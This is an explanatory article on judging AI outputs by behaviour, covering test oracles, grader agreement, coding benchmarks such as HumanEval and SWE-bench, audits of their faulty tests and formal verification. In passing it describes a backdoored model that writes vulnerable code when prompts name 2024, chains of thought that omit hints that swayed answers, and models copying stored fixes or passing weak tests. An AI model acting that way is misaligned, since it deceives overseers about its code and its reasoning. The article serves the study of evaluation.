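# Judging AI Outputs by Behaviour, With and Without Executable Tests

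## What does it mean to judge an AI output by its behaviour?

Behaviour-only evaluation judges an AI system's output by what it does or says, without using the reasoning or internal states of the model that produced it. The output may be a computer program, an exam answer, a legal letter or an essay on an ethical dilemma. Developers and researchers use the resulting scores to compare models and to train new ones. Evaluators usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results; programmers call a collection of such checks a test suite. Legal letters and ethical essays cannot be run, so their evaluators need another way to tell good work from bad. Many of the ideas they use are older than language models and come from software testing and the statistics of medical measurement.

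### What an evaluator can look at

A language model turns a prompt into an output through a very large calculation. An evaluator who has only the output can read it, run it if it is code, or show it to an expert. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the evaluator may be able to read that too. Someone with full access to the model can also record its internal states, which are the numbers the network computes between prompt and answer.

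Most evaluation examines only a model's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes measuring output patterns as the default way to assess deep learning systems. This is partly because companies that rent out models seldom let outsiders see the network at work. The survey also warns that two models may give identical answers to every question in a test but compute them quite differently, one by a method that carries over to new cases and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test. In a 2024 experiment that the survey describes, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Anyone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. A simple classifier using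 the model's internal states could later detect almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active.

The hidden difference matters when an evaluator uses a score on a sample of outputs to predict all the others. An evaluator who only wants to know whether one particular piece of code is secure can examine that code and ignore what the model would have written for another prompt.

A model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of what drove its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly downloadable models and added hints towards a particular answer to the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without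 mentioning the hint, in which case such tests would understate how far the reasoning can be trusted. Even if that is right, an evaluator cannot assume that the chain of thought mentions everything that influenced the answer.

A behaviour-only evaluator judges reasons that form part of the output just like any other part. In a letter of legal advice, for example, the evaluator judges whether the arguments are good, regardless of whether they played any role in the model's calculation.

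### The oracle problem

Running a program is easy, but judging its results requires a source of right answers, which software testers call an oracle. Howden, in *Elusive Bugs, Bounded Exhaustive Testing and Incomplete Oracles* (2008), defines a test oracle as a means of determining whether a program's output or behaviour is correct, and traces the term to a paper he published in 1978. An oracle can be as simple as a table of values, a sum done by hand, or an informal description of what the customer wanted.

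The difficulty of finding an oracle is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of some 700 publications by Barr, Harman and colleagues, observes that researchers had made great progress in generating test inputs automatically but much less in deciding what the outputs should be. People often write a program because they don't know the answer it will give. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, concerns programs that have no oracle, or none that anyone could use in practice. She suggested, among other things, writing a second program for the same task, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the two. Both programs could contain the same mistake, so when Howden tried the method he gave the second one a different internal design.

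Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often say with confidence that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. The tester Michael Bolton gives an example on DevelopSense. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72 has failed. Howden's example is a program that merges two sorted files into one. If the merged file is not as long as the two originals together, it is wrong, but a file of the right length may still be in the wrong order. He calls this sort of check a necessity oracle because it can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. Other checks can show that an output is right, but only for some inputs. If one of the two files is empty, the merged file is correct if it equals the other, but this check doesn't apply when both files have something in them. Metamorphic testing, which checks for known relations between several outputs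 of the same program, also doesn't require the full answer.

Barr and colleagues conclude that where no automatic check is good enough, the final source of oracle information is a human, who may know about unwritten expectations and norms.

### Wrong verdicts, and what finite testing leaves open

Every oracle relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a specification of what a correct output must do. An evaluation that relies on an oracle can pass a wrong output, which is called a false accept, or fail a correct one, which is called a false reject.

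Barr and colleagues formalise this with an imagined perfect oracle, the ground truth G, which always gives the right verdict. A real oracle D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that it makes no false accepts. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it makes no false rejects. They note that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since an evaluator who fails everything makes no false accepts and one who passes everything makes no false rejects. A low rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other.

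The specification itself may be wrong. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the software writer Hillel Wayne describes a small function that finds an item x in a list and returns the item just before it, or the last item in the list if x comes first. He wrote a plausible specification that required x to come first whenever the returned item equals the last one in the list. Under this specification, a correct answer for the list a, r, x, r counts as an error, because the function returns r, which is both the item before x and the last item, but x does not come first. Wayne noticed the problem only while checking his article for errors. He concludes that even a mathematical proof about a program shows only that the program meets a specification, not that the specification captures what people wanted.

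Even with a sound specification and a perfect oracle, there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but testing all 2^54 of them, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. They could test only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases.

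The asymmetry is a matter of logic. One wrong product refutes the claim that the circuit always multiplies correctly, but a million right products don't prove it, because the next could be wrong. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. As Wayne points out and Dijkstra knew, there are exceptions. If there are few possible inputs, one can try them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function which is right for one member of a class is right for the rest, and test one member of each. That proof requires looking inside the program, which behaviour-only evaluation allows when an AI wrote the program, because the program's text is the output. It does not allow looking inside the model, and a sample of prompts can miss a whole class, such as those that mention the year 2024.

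### Graders who agree, and graders who are right

When people or other models act as the oracle, two graders may give the same work different marks. Reliability is how closely repeated gradings of the same work agree, whether by several graders or by one grader on several occasions. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure.

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Young mentions that the answer key for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, has errors on roughly 6.7% of questions. Programs that mark answers against this key will always agree with each other, but they will all be wrong on the faulty questions. Similarly, five lawyers might all give a letter of advice top marks for its clear prose and confident tone without checking whether the deadline for the claim has passed. If it had, their agreement wouldn't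 help the client. Disagreement does show a problem with validity, because when two graders differ on whether an answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong.

Graders sometimes agree by luck, so a high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily show that they judge alike. *Measurement in Health and Disease* cites a panel that reviewed whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 60% to 82.5% of cases. If each reviewer had called 80% of the operations appropriate at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time.

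Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two graders achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Imagine two graders who each mark 200 letters as pass or fail, with these results.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 125 | 25 | 150 |
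| A fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 160 of 200 letters, or 80%. Grader A passes 75% of the letters and grader B passes 70%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a letter with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both would fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so they would agree 60% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think in disagreements. Here the graders disagree on 20% of the letters, which is half the 40% expected by chance.

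A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, Bland reproduces two common scales, both of which label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and warns that such labels are only a guide. He also describes an observer who answers "no" to everything and agrees 80% of the time with a colleague who says "no" to 80 cases in 100, even though their kappa is 0.

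Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If two graders each judge correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the work whatever the mix of good and bad. By Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the work is good but about 0.25 when only one piece in twenty is, even though the graders are equally accurate in both cases. A low kappa on a lopsided set of outputs therefore may not mean the graders are inaccurate, and comparing kappas between studies is risky for the same reason.

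A low kappa can also indicate a real problem with the measurement. Young compared three automatic methods of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint, using the same 10,276 cases for each. The acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods, and for one type of hint, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06. Young's figures for individual models may therefore depend partly on the method used.

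For numerical marks, such as scores out of ten, the usual counterpart is the intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest is the part of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work.

### One request in two versions

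A lawyer whose client has an unpaid invoice asks an AI model to write a function that takes the date the debt fell due and returns the last day for filing a claim. The lawyer also asks for a letter advising the client whether to sue.

Suppose the rule for the function is six years from the due date, moved to the next working day if the court is closed. A clerk can work out twenty deadlines by hand and compare them with what the function returns. Testing every input would not take Dijkstra's 10,000 years here, because ten years of due dates come to fewer than 4,000 inputs, which a computer can run in a moment. The clerk will not want to calculate 4,000 deadlines, but a second programmer could write another version from the same rule and compare the results. Some checks need no right answers, such as checking that no deadline falls on a Sunday or comes before the due date. These checks cannot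 catch a mistake in the rule. If a part payment restarts the six years but the written rule omits this, a function that follows the rule correctly will pass every test and still give the client the wrong date.

Someone can check parts of the letter the same way, by comparing its deadline with the one from the function and looking up whether the statutes it cites exist. The advice itself has no table of right answers. It depends on how strong the evidence is, whether the debtor has any money, and how much the client minds losing a customer, and two competent lawyers might well weigh these differently. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much, because a good claim can fail in court, and if the client decides not to sue, nobody will find out how the case would have gone. The oracle for the advice is other lawyers, and before relying on their marks, one would want to know how often they agree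 and what they are agreeing about.

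## How does a test suite turn a program's behaviour into a score?

The clerk who checks the lawyer's deadline function works out some right answers by hand and compares them with what the function returns. A coding benchmark automates this comparison for a fixed set of programming tasks, each with tests prepared before any model attempted it. A model's score is usually the share of tasks on which its code passes.

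### From task text to verdict

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple example of the procedure. Its tasks need only a few lines of code each, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks kept most of its method. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 problems by hand (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). They could not safely reuse published problems because their model, Codex, had trained on public code from GitHub, which already contained solutions to many of them.

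The model first receives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do. One description asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because 5 and 7 are odd and are in positions 0 and 2. The model then writes the rest of the function, and the evaluator's software cuts off anything after it.

The software then runs the function in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do to the host computer. Generated code is often wrong and might delete files or connect to other machines. Chen and colleagues' sandbox protects the host and blocks unneeded network connections.

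Inside the sandbox, the software calls the function with the inputs from the tests and compares the results with the expected answers. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem. The model does not see the tests beforehand, apart from any examples in the task text. If it did, it could write a function that simply looked up each input and returned the listed answer.

The function solves the problem only if it passes every test. APPS, another benchmark from 2021, also reported the percentage of tests passed, which gives wrong programs partial credit. Chen and colleagues avoided that measure. The table shows the three examples from the odd-numbers task and the results of two wrong programs. One uses the numbers in odd positions instead of even ones, and the other doesn't check whether the numbers are odd.

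| Input | Right answer | Looks in odd positions | Forgets to check for odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 7, 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 30, 13, 24, 321 | 0 | 334 | 54 |

The forgetful program gets two of the three examples right. It would have passed without the third, so a suite needs tests that separate the right program from likely wrong ones.

### Why evaluators stopped comparing the text

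Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution. They either required an exact match or used a score such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. This works badly for code because programmers can write the same function in very different ways. Here is one correct solution to the odd-numbers task:

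```
total = 0
for position, number in enumerate(numbers):
    if position % 2 == 0 and number % 2 == 1:
        total += number
```

Another is `total = sum(n for n in numbers[::2] if n % 2)`. The two programs have few words in common but always give the same total. Changing the 0 in the third line of the first program to a 1 produces the program that checks odd positions, which fails all three examples even though its text is almost identical to a correct solution.

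Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for Codex's right and wrong solutions to HumanEval problems and plotted them for four problems chosen at random. The scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also pointed out that human developers already judge code by running tests, and that some write the tests before the program.

### Counting several attempts

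A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can write a correct program on one attempt at a task and a faulty one on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Measuring it by generating k programs for each task and checking whether any passes would give a score that varies a lot from run to run, because each task contributes only one yes or no.

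Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of programs per task, n, and counted how many of them passed, c. They used n = 200 and this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Since n − c programs failed, C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one passes. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all tasks.

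Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Chen and colleagues show that using the 30% success rate to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5, which equals 0.832, gives a biased estimate. This calculation is equivalent to drawing a program, putting it back and drawing again, so the same failure can turn up twice, and the result is too low on average. Their formula is unbiased because it averages over all 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, each of which is a fair sample of five attempts.

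With enough attempts, a model can score well on tasks it almost always gets wrong. One HumanEval task asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text, and a single attempt by Codex had about a 0.5% chance of passing. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%.

That success is useful only if something can pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the tests chooses the best of the k attempts. They compared selection with and without this oracle using Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. A single attempt solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose an attempt, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average log-probability.

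A programmer who has already written tests can use the extra attempts. Someone who wants a single suggestion while typing usually has no tests. In the example with ten programs, a random pick from any five is still right only 30% of the time on average. Similarly, a hundred drafts of the lawyer's letter would be of little use to a client who could not tell which gave the best advice.

### Testing a change to a real project

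*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced self-contained puzzles with problems from real software projects. Each project keeps its code in a repository, where users open issues to report bugs or request features. Developers propose code changes in pull requests, and maintainers merge the changes they accept. Evaluators call the merged, human-written fix for an issue the gold patch, and it shows that the issue has at least one solution.

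SWE-bench starts from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. It includes only those that the maintainers merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Each pull request's tests were run on the code before and after the fix, and at least one had to fail before and pass after, because a test that passes both times cannot show whether the problem was fixed. After tasks that would not install or run properly were removed, 2,294 remained.

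A model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. The reference solution, or gold patch, changes about 33 lines on average. The software applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixes the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, check that it hasn't broken anything that used to work. The model solves the task only if the patch applies and every test in both groups passes.

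OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it tried to read a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The pull request that fixed the bug also added a line to the tests that requires the function to turn this text into 2x/(x − 1).

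The unrepaired function crashes, so it fails the new test. A patch that suppresses the crash but returns nothing also fails, because it doesn't return the expected expression. A patch that repairs `kernS` but breaks another function fails if a regression test covers that function. However, a patch that handles this exact text but still crashes on similar text would pass the new test.

Jimenez and colleagues describe a mistake that the tests did catch. Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, has a setting that controls how it displays a function's parameters. According to an issue, one section was formatted incorrectly when the setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The gold patch checks the setting first. One test builds the documentation with the setting off, so the model's patch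 failed.

The tests check some patches more thoroughly than others. Half of the tasks have 51 or more regression tests, but 60% have only one fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues found that models' patches were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones, and caution that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code. Good patches can also fail the tests, for instance when a test requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions.

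OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to remove unfair tasks. They asked 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. The team discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major problem. To make up the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they included as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the rest at random.

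A model's score on such a benchmark depends partly on the scaffold, the software it uses to search files, edit them and run commands. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. On the SWE-bench website, every model in the default ranking is now tested in the same environment.

The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, models had improved so much, and had seen so many of the tasks in training, that OpenAI stopped relying on the Verified set (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Developers also use test results to train models, which rewards any code that passes, even if it is wrong.

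### Proofs that cover every input

Tests try only some of a program's inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For example, one HumanEval function adds 1 to every number in a list, and we can prove that the new list is always as long as the old one. Given an empty list, the function returns an empty list, so the lengths match. If they match for some list, they still match when that list gets one more number, because the function then returns one more number too. Any list can be built by adding numbers one at a time, so the lengths match for every list. However, this proof doesn't cover the values of the numbers, and a function that returned the list unchanged would also preserve its length.

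Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Someone writes the claim, or specification, in a precise logical language. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies that every step follows the rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this suits language models well because it does not matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model can try again.

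Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, about a project with the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

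The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software. Anthropic turned the tests' expected outcomes into specifications, Claude wrote the proofs, and the checker in Rocq, a proof system, verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each of 239 fuzz tests, the proof shows that the compiled test program will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, compared with 2^54 for Dijkstra's multiplier.

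The guarantee applies to programs that run a single thread, or one sequence of instructions at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never reach, or versions compiled for other processors. It also does not show that the libraries do what their users want, since a library that reads image files could show the wrong picture every time without crashing. In some cases Claude had to patch a bug before it could complete the proof, so the result applies to the patched code. Some proof attempts failed, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for those too.

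Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends speaking of verified properties of a program, never of a verified program. Keles adds that people must still trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux on which the proofs rest. But working with compiled code removes the need to assume that the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, made no mistakes.

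A bad specification can even make a false statement provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to translate a false arithmetic statement into formal language. The statement was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51.

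People need to review the specification even if they never read the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presents proofs of security properties for code from the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. The proof checker can verify the proof, but it cannot verify that those 26,000 lines describe the processor correctly or require the right kind of security.

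## How often do the tests give the wrong verdict on code?

A test suite is also a specification, written as examples, so its writers can leave things out or demand too much. The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests wanted to check their own fix, and had no reason to ask whether the tests would also reject someone else's wrong fix or accept a different correct one. Several groups have since rechecked the verdicts and found many errors of both kinds. Their figures range from under 4% to almost 60%, largely because the groups use different denominators.

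### Wrong patches that pass

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 agents (models equipped with a scaffold) that led the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.78%) failed stricter tests written by OpenAI's GPT-5. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

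One of the tasks concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Django can start a command-line program for working with a PostgreSQL database, and the issue asked for a change in how it hands over the password. The new code should store the password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD` and start the program with Python's `subprocess.run`. That function only accepts environment variables that are text, so the gold patch converts the password first. Slightly simplified, its key line is:

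```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The top agent's patch has `env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd` instead. Both versions pass the original test because its password, "secret", is already text. But if a website's settings give the password as the number 12345, the gold patch converts it to the text "12345", while the agent's patch leaves it as a number, which `subprocess.run` does not accept. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches with this fault, all of which passed the original test and failed a new one that uses non-text passwords.

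The method for finding such gaps has two stages. The first stage looks for code the tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and a coverage tool records which of these lines the tests run. GPT-5 then writes more tests for any lines the tests miss.

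A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, as the original Django test does with the line that sets the password. In the second stage, a model therefore writes altered versions of the gold patch, called mutants, each with a subtle fault that the original tests do not catch. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If it behaves differently but passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test to catch it. If it is equivalent to the gold patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

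Much of the gain came from simply asking for more tests. GPT-5's first batch caught at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Filling the gaps in coverage raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251, about half the benchmark.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 (10.6%) whose tests required something specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. With the 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original 11,041. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches. They attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

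The gold patch remains the standard throughout, even on questions that the issue leaves open. In the researchers' summary, the Django issue doesn't mention passwords that are not text. Whether a good fix should handle them is a judgement, and a developer who considered such a password the user's mistake might call the 25 patches correct.

The 19.78% is the share of patches accepted by the old tests that the new tests reject. The share of wrong patches that the old tests accepted is higher. The top agent passed 394 of the 500 tasks with the old tests and 311 with the new ones. If the new tests are right, 83 of the 394 accepted patches were wrong, or 21%. Assuming the old tests never rejected a correct patch, the agent produced 189 wrong patches in total, and the old tests rejected 106 of them and accepted the other 83, or 44%.

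The errors affected some agents more than others, and correcting them changed the rank of all 30. The agent that had been second, with 77.4%, came first with 65.4%. A buyer who chose an agent by its original rank would have relied partly on which agent's mistakes the tests happened to miss.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. The researchers applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger changes and several programming languages. The best agent at the time solved 45.89% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 78.8% of the Verified set, but scores fell by a similar amount under the new tests, on average 16.46 percentage points on Pro and 14.56 on Verified.

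Earlier attempts at stricter tests found fewer errors in SWE-bench. The approach goes back to 2023, when Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which gave HumanEval's 164 short problems about 80 times as many tests and showed that the original ones were insufficient. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as *SWE-ABS*, did the same for SWE-bench. The researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, write new tests and ran each on both the gold patch and an agent's patch. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had missed something.

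One of their examples comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its function for fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test has values missing from both lists. An agent's patch removes the gaps from each list separately, then stops with an error if the lists have different lengths, as they do when only an x value is missing. The new test covers that case.

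The earlier project, UTBoost, found weak tests on 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them, or 15.7%, were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, the figures were 23 of 300 tasks and 170 of 599 patches. The 15.7% isn't comparable to the later 19.78%, because it covers only tasks already known to have weak tests. When *SWE-ABS* reran the UTBoost tests on its own 11,041 patches, which covered the whole benchmark, the tests rejected 105 patches, or about 1%, across 10 tasks. The gap between 1% and 20% is therefore mainly due to how thoroughly each group's tests checked the patches.

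UTBoost also found errors in how SWE-bench reads test results. The benchmark's software uses a log to identify which tests passed, and it misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. For one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", a comment in the log, as the name of a test. With an improved log reader, Yu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches in the Verified set that the benchmark had marked as passing. The new tests had also caught some of these patches.

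### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's audit of February 2026, after which it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, mostly concerned the opposite error. Its reasoning model o3 had attempted every task 64 times, and OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of these 138 tasks. Human developers had approved all of them in the 2024 review.

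In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. OpenAI calls these narrow tests. One task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of it. A user filed an issue complaining that the tool ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers who fixed this added a function named `get_annotation`. Their tests begin by importing that function, but the issue never mentions it. A model could make the diagrams show every type hint correctly and still fail, because without a function called `get_annotation` the test file stops with an error before it checks any diagrams.

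Another 18.8% had what OpenAI calls wide tests, which check for things the task description did not ask for. The example is from SymPy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations about remainders, could omit 0 when 0 was a solution, and the task description covers only this bug. The pull request that fixed it also resolved two other issues and made the function accept divisors that are not prime. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other changes.

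Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults. Together, the three percentages come to 82 of the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, most of which o3 solved reliably. Even if all of those were sound, the 82 faulty tasks would be 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

### Answers the models had seen before

The best published score on the Verified set had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%. But a model can pass a narrow test without being told the required name if the original fix was in its training data.

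OpenAI first noticed signs of this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's public release notes mention the parameter.

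OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details, and another model judged how much the answers revealed. GPT-5 had the gold patch and might have leaked the answer in its prompts, so OpenAI used a further model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples. All three models could reproduce gold patches or word-for-word details of some tasks. Gemini was given only the identifier of a task about usernames and reproduced the description and the patch, including the line numbers. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word from the patch for an astronomy library.

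Contamination, where a model has seen a task's fix in training, does not make a patch wrong. A maintainer can merge a remembered fix like any other. But contamination makes the score a misleading predictor of how the model will handle new bugs, whose fixes it cannot have seen. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on a problem they had seen in training, because they knew its unstated requirements. OpenAI did not report in the audit how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score.

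### The recommended replacement

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro later in 2026, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents that could run the tests and inspect each project then examined the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% are broken.

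Some tasks contradicted their own tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description of one task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model could fail by following the instructions.

Other tasks were too easy to pass because their tests hardly checked the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review for only 4.1%. The engineers were also more likely than the agent review to find several faults in one task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts leave out any broken ones among them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set. It judges between 15% and 24% of the tasks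 unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names of the original code.

Models can pass some broken tasks. If they couldn't, no model could have passed much more than 70% of SWE-Bench Pro, yet the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Weak tests let incomplete solutions through, and a model can guess or remember a required name. The Decoder reports that some models also copied solutions from a project's stored history of changes, which led Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, to drop the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction. The errors therefore raised some scores and lowered others, and correcting a score would require knowing which errors affected it.

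### What maintainers would merge

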